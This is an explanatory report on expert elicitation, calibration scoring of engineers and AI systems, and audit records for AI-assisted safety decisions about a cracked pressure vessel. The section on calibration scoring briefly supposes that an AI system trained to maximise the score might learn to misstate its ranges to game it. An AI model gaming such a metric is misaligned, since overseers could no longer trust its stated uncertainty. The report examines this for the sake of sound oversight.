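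Some evidence suggests that the scores measure expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which Cooke and Louis Goossens tested teachers and students at a technical training institution. The teachers scored significantly better than the students on technical questions but not on general knowledge.

Cooke and Goossens also compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 studies. They scored each combination with the same formula and seed questions that had been used to set the performance weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out that such a test may not show how well the weights work on new questions.

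In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke addressed part of this objection by using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies on an index that multiplies calibration by information. They scored lower on calibration alone, with about three-quarters of the equal-weight score when four-fifths of the questions were used to set the weights. Their overall scores were higher because their combined ranges were about twice as informative.

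Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the decision. For the vessel, a range whose upper limit is too low could be fatal, while a range that is too wide would reduce production. A plant could reasonably calculate both combinations and be suspicious of a restart that only the performance-weighted one supports.

Clemen and other critics also object that the calibration score is not a "proper" scoring rule, because experts do not always score best by stating what they really believe. An engineer who answers ten questions and whose ranges contain all ten true values, five above her medians and five below, has a calibration score of 0.55. If she deliberately sets one range too high and another too low, her counts become 1, 4, 4 and 1 and her score rises to 0.83. Few engineers would do this, but an AI system trained to maximise the score might learn to.

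The answers to seed questions can also share a hidden cause. Suppose six of the ten cracks came from one plant, where an unrecorded heating fault made them all grow fast. An engineer who didn't know about the fault might see all six exceed her 95% values. If the other four split evenly around her medians, her calibration score would be about 0.00003, as though she had made six separate mistakes. According to *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, one such anomaly can give a perfectly calibrated expert a very bad score, and critics of the model had not discussed this. An analyst can reduce the risk by taking the seed questions from different plants.

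### Earthquakes at nuclear sites

Engineers who design a nuclear plant need to know how strongly the ground could shake in an earthquake so rare that nobody has recorded one there. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked experts to help estimate this hazard at 69 reactor sites in the eastern United States. The Electric Power Research Institute, with money from nuclear utilities, did the same for 56 of those sites. Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996), in *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation*, report that the two studies used essentially the same data but got significantly different results, mostly because they combined the experts' answers differently.

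The NRC, the Department of Energy and the institute then sponsored a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, known as SSHAC, to recommend a common procedure. It appeared in 1997 as NUREG/CR-6372. The 2018 version, NUREG-2213, is NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*. It separates the people who argue for a model from the people who judge it:

| Role | Task | Limit |
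|---|---|---|
| Resource expert | Presents data and their weaknesses | May not argue for a particular model |
| Proponent | Argues for one model and answers challenges | Has no part in weighting the models |
| Evaluator | Assesses all the data and models, then builds the final model | Must be impartial, even about a model he or she published |
| Participatory peer review panel | Follows the work from the start and challenges gaps and weak reasons | Judges whether the evaluators justified their model, not whether it agrees with it |

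A person may change roles if everyone present knows about it. For instance, an evaluator can argue for her own model in the morning and return to judging all the models in the afternoon.

The evaluators must represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the distribution's upper and lower limits. If they leave out a model that other specialists have proposed, they must document why. They may not give a token weight to a model they consider indefensible just to look thorough.

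For the vessel, the result might be three branches with weights that add up to 1:

| Assumption about growth | Growth by next shutdown | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The handbook rate applies | 0.5 mm | 0.3 |
| Each start adds as much as at the earlier plant | 3 mm | 0.5 |
| Growth speeds up as the crack deepens | 6 mm | 0.2 |

The average is 2.85 millimetres. If the vessel can tolerate 5 millimetres, the average is within the limit, but the evaluators have given a 20% probability to the last branch, in which the vessel fails. A file that contained only the average would leave out that risk. If the file also contains the branches, a reader who thinks the last one should have a probability of 0.4 can see that the probability of failure doubles.

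This procedure has no seed questions, which is its main difference from Cooke's model. NRC states that no quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the defensible range, and that the study would be unnecessary if such a test existed. Confidence therefore rests on the procedure and on the peer review panel's closing letter. This is a weakness, because a panel can confirm that experts followed the rules without knowing whether their ranges are too narrow. A sponsor could combine the two methods by having the evaluators estimate shaking in recorded earthquakes they had not studied, which would give the panel some evidence of their calibration.

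To guard against anchoring, NRC suggests showing early results only as ratios to a base case, so that nobody works towards a familiar number. It also advises evaluators not to document their preliminary models in detail, because people who have written a long justification are reluctant to abandon it. This conflicts with the advice to record engineers' reasons when they make a decision. Short, dated notes would probably satisfy both aims, since they preserve the reasons without giving engineers a long justification to defend.

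NRC is less convincing when it claims that making experts aware of biases is the most effective way to counter them. A warning did not measurably help Bertović's trainees, although they were checking a report rather than stating their own uncertainty.

### When is elicited judgement acceptable?

Kotra and colleagues wrote their guidance, NUREG-1563, for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Department of Energy had to predict how the repository would behave over thousands of years, and NRC staff had already criticised the department for using expert judgement in place of data.

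Under the guidance, an applicant should consider a formal elicitation if at least one of these conditions applies:

- data are not reasonably obtainable, or the analysis is impractical;
- the uncertainties are large and matter to the safety case;
- more than one model fits the data;
- someone has to judge whether a supposedly cautious assumption really is cautious.

The vessel meets the second and third conditions. But Kotra and colleagues add that elicitation is not an acceptable substitute for data that someone could reasonably obtain. If a laboratory could heat and cool a sample of the same steel 240 times in three weeks, the plant should order that test before it convenes a panel. In the meantime, the engineer's estimate would still be a reason to keep the vessel shut.

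The guidance sets out nine steps, which include defining the objective, choosing and training the experts, questioning them in private, giving them feedback and documenting the result. Experts must be willing to be named alongside their judgements and to disclose conflicts of interest. In an earlier NRC study of severe reactor accidents, experts could stay anonymous.

The file must show what the organisers did, why, and who took part. It must contain each expert's own estimate and reasoning, kept separate from any later processing by the analysts, such as smoothing or averaging. If an expert revises an estimate after feedback, the file must also include the reason. When new data could change the experts' opinions, the applicant should re-examine the result.

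The rule on individual estimates is especially valuable for safety. Suppose four engineers expect the crack to grow by 3, 3, 4 and 12 millimetres, and the vessel can tolerate 8. The average is 5.5, so the vessel passes. Under NUREG-1563, the plant would have to preserve the estimate of 12, ask the other engineers to comment on it, and show how it would affect the decision.

NUREG-1563 and the SSHAC guidelines are not binding, and following them does not guarantee that the regulator will accept the result. But a poorly run or poorly documented elicitation weakens an applicant's case.

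### What it costs

SSHAC studies have four levels. A Level 1 study can have about two evaluators and two peer reviewers. A Level 3 study needs at least five evaluators, and often two teams of that size. It also needs three workshops, a project manager who works on it at least half-time and, ideally, five reviewers. If fifteen people attend three workshops of three days each, the workshops alone take 135 person-days. According to the NRC, the largest increase in cost and time comes between Levels 2 and 3. Sponsors accept this increase for nuclear plants because the result should withstand challenge and last for years. By 2018, every American nuclear power plant had a Level 3 study. A cheaper study can be enough for narrower questions. For example, NRC staff took part in a Level 2 study, published in 2021, of how soil and rock at a site alter earthquake shaking.

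Cooke's model takes less time. If each question takes ten minutes, five engineers can answer ten seed questions in a little over eight hours between them. Finding suitable questions is harder, because the answers must be reliable, relevant and unknown to everyone on the panel.

Even eight hours is too long to spend on each of a hundred vessel assessments, but it is worth spending on a number used in all of them, such as crack growth per start in this steel. Once the plant has a tested range for that number, it can put a cautious value into the specification, and a fixed check can apply that value to every vessel.

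A shorter version suits daily work. On each assessment she signs, the engineer can write three values for the crack's depth at the next scan, which takes a minute or two. After a few years, her old assessments can be used as seed questions because the scans will have supplied the answers, though they will mostly cover vessels that she allowed to restart.

### Scoring an AI system on the same questions

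An analyst can ask an AI system for the same three values on the same seed questions and score its answers with the same formulas. The system should get the same information as the engineers, and the answers must not be in its training data. The plant's own unpublished scans therefore make much better seed questions than textbook examples.

Early results show that AI systems' ranges need this kind of test. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), language models gave ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. The engineer's colleague, whose 90% ranges contained four of ten true values, did about as badly as the best model. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help. The models did well on commonly discussed topics but struggled with specialised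 health data, which suggests they may also struggle with questions about one grade of steel.

The study corrected the overconfidence with conformal prediction, which widens new ranges according to how far earlier ones missed. In a simple form, the analyst finds the AI system's largest miss in ten seed questions, say 4 millimetres, and extends every new range by 4 millimetres at each end. The widened range has at least a 10 in 11 chance of containing the next true value if the next question is of the same kind as the seeds.

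*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used Cooke-style weights to combine several language models. The weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they were not best on every measure. They helped most when a model was reliable in one subject and poor in another, because the model could be given more weight only in the subject where it was reliable. A crack-rating system could likewise be scored separately for plants that run steadily and plants that often stop.

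Comparing an AI system's estimates with those of experts is easier than comparing them with the truth, but it provides weaker evidence of accuracy. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) set up panels of five experts simulated by a language model and compared their risk estimates with those of two human panels. The models' estimates tracked the human medians well on probabilities but diverged on counts, such as the number of attackers. One model's estimates differed from one human panel's by an average of 12.8 percentage points, although both ranked the tasks in the same order. Nobody knew the right answers, so the comparison cannot show whether the models or the people were closer to them.

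Pooling the estimates can also let an AI system override the engineer. Suppose the AI system earns a calibration score of 0.60 and an information score of 1.2, for a weight of 0.72. The engineer's weight is 0.20, so the AI system has 78% of the total. If it predicts 0.5 mm of growth and she predicts 3 mm, the combined estimate will mostly follow the AI system, and the vessel may restart even though nobody has rejected her estimate. A plant that forbids AI outputs from overriding engineers would have to forbid this kind of pooling too, or score the AI system on the seed questions but keep its estimate separate from hers.

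## What should the audit record of an AI-assisted decision contain?

If the plant keeps the engineer's estimate separate from the AI system's, it has to store both where an outsider can find them. Suppose the plant restarts the vessel and it bursts eighteen months later, or keeps it shut down and the owners ask why they lost half a year's production. In either case, an investigator who wasn't there has to reconstruct the decision from the audit record, meaning the stored inputs, versions, outputs, reasons and approvals. The questions the investigator would ask determine what the record should contain.

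| Question | What to store |
|---|---|
| What did they decide? | The item, the decision, its conditions, and when it took effect |
| Who decided, and with what authority? | Name, licence or appointment, and any instruction from a manager |
| Which data did they use? | The files themselves, and a note of data they knew they lacked |
| Which AI system did they use? | Model and version, settings, full prompt, connected tools |
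| What was the AI output? | The complete output with its warnings, and when the engineer first opened it |
| What did the engineer think beforehand? | Her dated verdict, her range, and the cue behind them, in her own words |
| Why did the two differ? | The fact or assumption in dispute |
| What would have changed the decision? | A measurement, test result or document |
| Who overrode whom? | Whose conclusion took effect, and any objection still open |
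| Who reviewed it? | The reviewer's independence, and his own verdict before he read the others |
| How did it turn out? | The next inspection result, as a new entry |

Software can fill in most of the rows about data, versions and outputs, but only the people involved can explain their reasoning, and they can do so reliably only when they make the decision.

The row on what would have changed the decision is easy to leave out. The plant can use it to decide which measurement is worth paying for, and a reviewer can use it to distinguish a reasoned objection from a stubborn one. If the engineer writes "nothing", the reviewer should ask more questions.

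A correct calculation can still have a poor record. In the older wing-spar record that Tan audited, the solver's forces balanced to machine precision, but the item failed because nobody had cited evidence that the solver was valid for that kind of analysis. The audit also required the record to name a person with authority to approve the work and to describe what the AI had contributed.

### The record for the cracked vessel

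The entries below are invented, but use the figures from the engineer's interview and estimate.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Vessel stays shut. Effective 12 March, 14:20. Review when the heating test is finished |
| Authority | The engineer, under the plant's written appointment for pressure equipment. The plant manager asked for a restart at 11:30 |
| Data | Ultrasonic scan, weld drawing, log of starts. No growth data for this steel under frequent starts |
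| AI system | Crack-rating system, version 4.2, with a conventional solver. Growth rate from the handbook |
| AI output | "Fit" for two years, reliability index 3, no warnings. Opened at 10:05 |
| Engineer's view beforehand | "Unfit", 09:40. Growth of 1, 3 or 7 mm (5%, 50% and 95% values). "The crack is on the side of the weld that heats first. It bothered me before I could say why." |
| Difference | The handbook rate comes from plants that run steadily. She expects 240 starts, at 0.0125 mm each |
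| What would change it | Less than 1 mm of growth in a sample of this steel after 240 heating cycles |
| Override | The engineer overrides the AI output. The manager's objection about lost production stays on file |
| Review | An engineer from another site wrote "unfit, low confidence" at 13:15, then read both verdicts |
| Outcome | Blank until the next scan |

An investigator can now see how far apart the two conclusions were. Suppose the vessel can tolerate 5 millimetres of growth. Drawing a straight line between the engineer's middle and upper values gives her probability of exceeding it:

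1 − (0.50 + 0.45 × 2/4) = 0.275.

The AI system's figure of about 1 in 740 is roughly 200 times smaller. Almost all of that gap comes from the growth rate, so refining the rest of the calculation would not resolve the disagreement.

The record should keep the quotation about the weld, even though an editor would probably delete it. It captures tacit knowledge that someone can test later by checking old scans to see whether cracks grew faster on the side that heats first. If they didn't, staff at the plant will know that this cue is worthless.

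A short form with the decision, the signatory, the files and the versions is enough where a second calculation can settle any doubt, as with an ordinary floor beam. The full eleven-field record should be reserved for decisions that are hard to reverse and for every disagreement.

### Protecting the record from later changes

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing the crack's depth in the file from 5 to 2 millimetres would produce a very different hash. Anyone who has the original hash can therefore tell whether the file has changed.

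Each new record can also include the hash of the one before. If r_n is the nth record and H is the hash function, then

h_n = H(r_n, h_{n−1}).

In a hash chain, altering an old record changes every later hash. But a plant that controls the whole chain can alter a record and recompute the hashes that follow. To guard against this, the plant can send the latest hash each day to an outside time-stamping service, which signs the hash and the time without seeing the records.

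Hashes and time stamps prove that a file existed at a certain time and has not changed since, but not that its contents were true or complete.

*Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* describes a wind turbine project that logged each tool the AI system ran, each parameter it changed and each solver's exit code. Because the system chose its corrections from a predefined list, an outsider can check a correction without knowing what went on inside the language model. Even with the log, a rerun may take a different path, because the model's higher-level choices vary with random sampling. For regulatory submissions, the paper recommends several runs with different random seeds and fixed tool definitions.

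Before the AI system wrote anything, Tan fixed the acceptance criteria, material data, analysis plans and checking tools with a manifest of 61 hashes. An outsider can therefore see that nobody relaxed the convergence limit after the flange stress failed to meet it.

Even this careful record had gaps. Tan reported at the time that all 61 files still matched after the run, but nobody had kept the output of that check. Tan repeated the check on 2 October 2026, got the same result, and rightly reported it as a later check. The plan called for high reasoning effort, but Tan could not enforce that setting. The interface also didn't identify the model that answered, so the record contains only the model that Tan requested. A plant's record should have separate entries for the version the plant requested and the version the supplier confirmed.

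### Evidence for the safety case, or a doubt about it

The assurance case also needs to include the vessel's record. The reliability index is evidence for the claim that the vessel can run safely until the next shutdown. The engineer's objection belongs beside that evidence as a doubt about the growth rate. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of doubt a "defeater".

A doubt stays open until someone answers it with evidence, such as the heating test, or an authorised person accepts the remaining risk and signs for it. Until then the claim is unsupported, even if many other documents are consistent with it. Links in the record should work in both directions, so that anyone who opens the AI calculation sees the doubt, and anyone who changes the growth rate sees which vessels depend on it.

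### Standards for AI logging

The AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems, but the two standards that would supply the detail are unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, which covers event logging in AI systems. A log entry can contain a time, source, event type, data and severity, and the draft's examples of events include user overrides. Developers must explain how accurate their time stamps are and what the system does if the log runs out of memory.

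The European companion is prEN 18229-1, published for comment as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It refers to the international standard and includes an annex on how its clauses relate to the Act. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German electrotechnical association VDE, the drafters intend it to become a harmonised standard, which would give those who follow it a presumption of compliance with the Act.

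*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that, on 5 June 2026, the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was still at the comment stage. A standards catalogue lists the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 for June 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

Even when finished, these standards may not ensure that the engineer's reasons are recorded. An entry reading "user override, 14:20" would show that she rejected the output, but not why. The ISO/IEC draft allows people to add notes to the log, where she could give her reasons, but optional notes are easy to skip. The draft's introduction also acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. Nobody at the plant thought to log starts as an input to crack ratings until the engineer objected.

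### Objections that never reached the decision-makers

On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers put their objection in writing. After managers overruled them, Joseph Kilminster, a vice president, signed a one-page fax that recommended launching. It listed the effects of cold on the O-rings as an "engineering assessment" and did not mention that engineers still objected. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, recorded his disagreement in his own notebook.

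The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who made the final launch decision did not know about the first written recommendation against launching or the engineers' continuing opposition. The objection was written down, but it wasn't attached to the document that released the launch. An open objection should therefore appear on the release, where the person who signs it cannot avoid seeing the objection.

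Seventeen years later, a piece of foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers tried three times to get images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an email describing the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the engineers had been put in the position of having to prove that the situation was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had been.

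NASA later wrote a formal dissent process into NPR 7120.5, its rules for managing space flight projects. A person who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a formal dissent. For a formal dissent, the parties write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The project keeps the document, which also goes to the next level of management. The dissenter may appeal as far as the NASA Administrator.

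Writing the agreed facts together is a good idea because it shows whether the parties dispute a fact or a risk. The requirement that a dissent rest on a "sound rationale" is weaker, because managers might decide that a doubt without numbers has none. They might have rejected Boisjoly's objection for that reason, since he could not quantify it.

A decision-maker can overrule a recorded dissent. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both declared "no go" for a shuttle launch because of possible foam loss. Administrator Michael Griffin overrode them. The shuttle returned safely, though that doesn't prove the two officials were wrong about the risk. Griffin knew whom he was overriding and why, unlike the managers who approved the Challenger launch.

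### Do staff trust a formal dissent process?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a process for staff dissent, the differing professional opinion programme, since around 1976. It apparently created the programme because some staff had taken technical concerns to the public, according to NRC's own history. NRC (2014) describes the programme as a way to bring staff views to the highest levels of its management. Staff can use it to dispute established agency positions, and a separate non-concurrence process lets them object to a document while it is still a draft.

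The evidence on trust is discouraging. Around 2016, the NRC Office of the Inspector General reported that employees worried about negative consequences from using either process. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15% of staff were willing to raise a safety concern through the differing-opinion programme, and 53% said their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. The organisation campaigns on nuclear safety and has long criticised the commission, but the inspector general's finding is consistent with these results.

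The commission also asked people who had used the differing-opinion programme what happened to them. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports that the commission circulated an internal study of reprisals in January 2018. Renee Pedersen, who had managed both processes, wrote the study. According to Utility Dive, everyone who responded to its 2016 survey felt excluded from work and passed over for promotion. Probably few people responded, since the scale on the NRC's chart of opinions filed each year stops at ten. People who felt badly treated may also have been more likely to reply. The survey can't establish how common retaliation was, but colleagues who hear such stories may stay silent anyway.

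The commission reviewed both processes in 2018, and its NRC follow-up plan included options for reporting retaliation. These surveys are several years old, so trust may have changed since.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors, wants the commission to scale its response to the safety significance of each dispute, so that differing views do not use up disproportionate resources. That is reasonable if someone other than the manager in the dispute judges the significance. Otherwise the manager can call the engineer's objection minor and give it a short answer.

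A small plant cannot copy a federal agency, but it can record an engineer's objection on the release form and let the engineer send it to somebody outside production. It should also check a year later whether people who objected have been promoted as often as their colleagues.

### What aircraft makers must tell the FAA

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA when they seek approval for a large passenger aircraft. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* reproduces the text. Manufacturers must describe any system that changes the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, as MCAS did. They must also disclose any failure they anticipate or have concluded would be hazardous or catastrophic, along with the related safety assessments.

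After its first submission, a manufacturer must still report any new information or design change that would materially alter what it has submitted. In its notice, the FAA advises manufacturers to report a possible design change once they are more likely than not to adopt it. The FAA must also set milestones during certification to check whether changes have made a system novel or unusual.

The notice, dated 17 March 2025, is not binding by itself. At that point the FAA had proposed but not finalized a rule to implement the law.

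The law might not require a company to tell the FAA about an individual engineer's dissent. The duty covers failures that "the applicant or holder anticipates or has concluded" would be severe. If an engineer thinks a failure would be catastrophic and her managers decide she is wrong, the company could argue that it has not concluded this. An open-objections field would make that argument harder, because the FAA could ask to see the entries and the answers. The law also covers only large aircraft, so it would not help the vessel's engineer.

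### How records fail, and how to catch it

An auditor should be able to tell a good record from one that only looks complete. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a test, which produces observations, from an audit, which has to judge whether the evidence is good enough for a particular claim. Its 44 requirements for audits of AI systems include one, added after a survey of 128 practitioners, on components that an outside supplier controls. Most ratings in the survey were favourable, but nobody has yet shown that the requirements improve real audits.

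The simplest test is to pick signed decisions at random and ask the engineer who signed each one to explain it without the file or an AI system. The auditor can give her the vessel's number and a drawing of the weld, since the test is not of her memory for figures. She should be able to explain what worried her, or why nothing did, and what would have changed her mind. The interview should be held within a week or two, because after three months an honest engineer may have forgotten her reasons.

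The auditor also needs to know how well someone could answer her questions after only skimming the file. She can give a colleague who never worked on the vessel five minutes with the file, take it away and ask him the same questions as the signatory. If the signatory does no better than the colleague, the signature is weak evidence that the signatory examined anything.

Suppose a plant makes 1,000 assessments a year, and one batch of 100 is signed without being read. If an auditor holds n interviews, each about a randomly chosen assessment, the chance that at least one covers an unread assessment is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which reaches 90% with 22 interviews. If an interview exposes an unread assessment only 80% of the time, the auditor needs 28 interviews for a 90% chance of exposing one. At twenty minutes each, 28 interviews take a little over nine hours.

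Auditors can more easily detect reasons written after the event if the plant uses time stamps from an outside source. They can compare the time of the reasons with the time of the release, then look for facts that the writer could not have known. For example, if a record dated 12 March cites a laboratory result from 20 March, at least part of it was written after its stated date. Later additions are harmless if they carry their own dates.

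Boilerplate is the same text repeated under every decision, such as "reviewed the evidence and found it acceptable". An auditor can check for it by taking ten records, removing the vessels' names, and asking another engineer to match the reasons to the files. Guessing would give one correct match on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time. If the engineer does no better than guessing, the reasons probably contain nothing specific to each vessel. Reasons for nearly identical vessels would also be hard to match, so the auditor should choose files that clearly differ.

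A fluent AI-written justification can pass that test, because a language model can readily include the right weld and crack depth. The unaided interview is a better check. The auditor can also add a plausible but false reason to a draft, such as that the crack is close to a nozzle, and see whether the engineer removes it before signing. The altered draft must stay out of the real file, and someone must tell the engineer about the false reason afterwards.

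Fear of liability leads engineers to leave their doubts out of the record. A court may order a company to hand over its files, so a lawyer may advise engineers not to write that a vessel worries them. Engineers may also fear being blamed unfairly, a risk that Ryan and colleagues describe. An auditor can use an anonymous survey to ask engineers how many objections they kept to themselves in the past year. If they report twelve and the files contain one objection, the plant has a problem that the files alone would not reveal. Engineers would have less reason to hide their doubts if the record also named whoever set the deadline.

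Storing everything can also make a record useless. One analysis in the wing-spar study produced output files of more than a gigabyte, too large for the programs Tan had planned to read them with, so Tan extracted only the final part. An auditor reviewing a hundred vessels won't read that much solver output for each one. The plant should keep the raw files but give auditors a one-page record to read first, with links to the files.

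The auditor can test that page by giving an outside engineer one hour to reconstruct a decision from it. She can also check the access log to see whether anyone has opened the records since the day they were signed. If nobody has, the reviewers are relying on the signatures alone.
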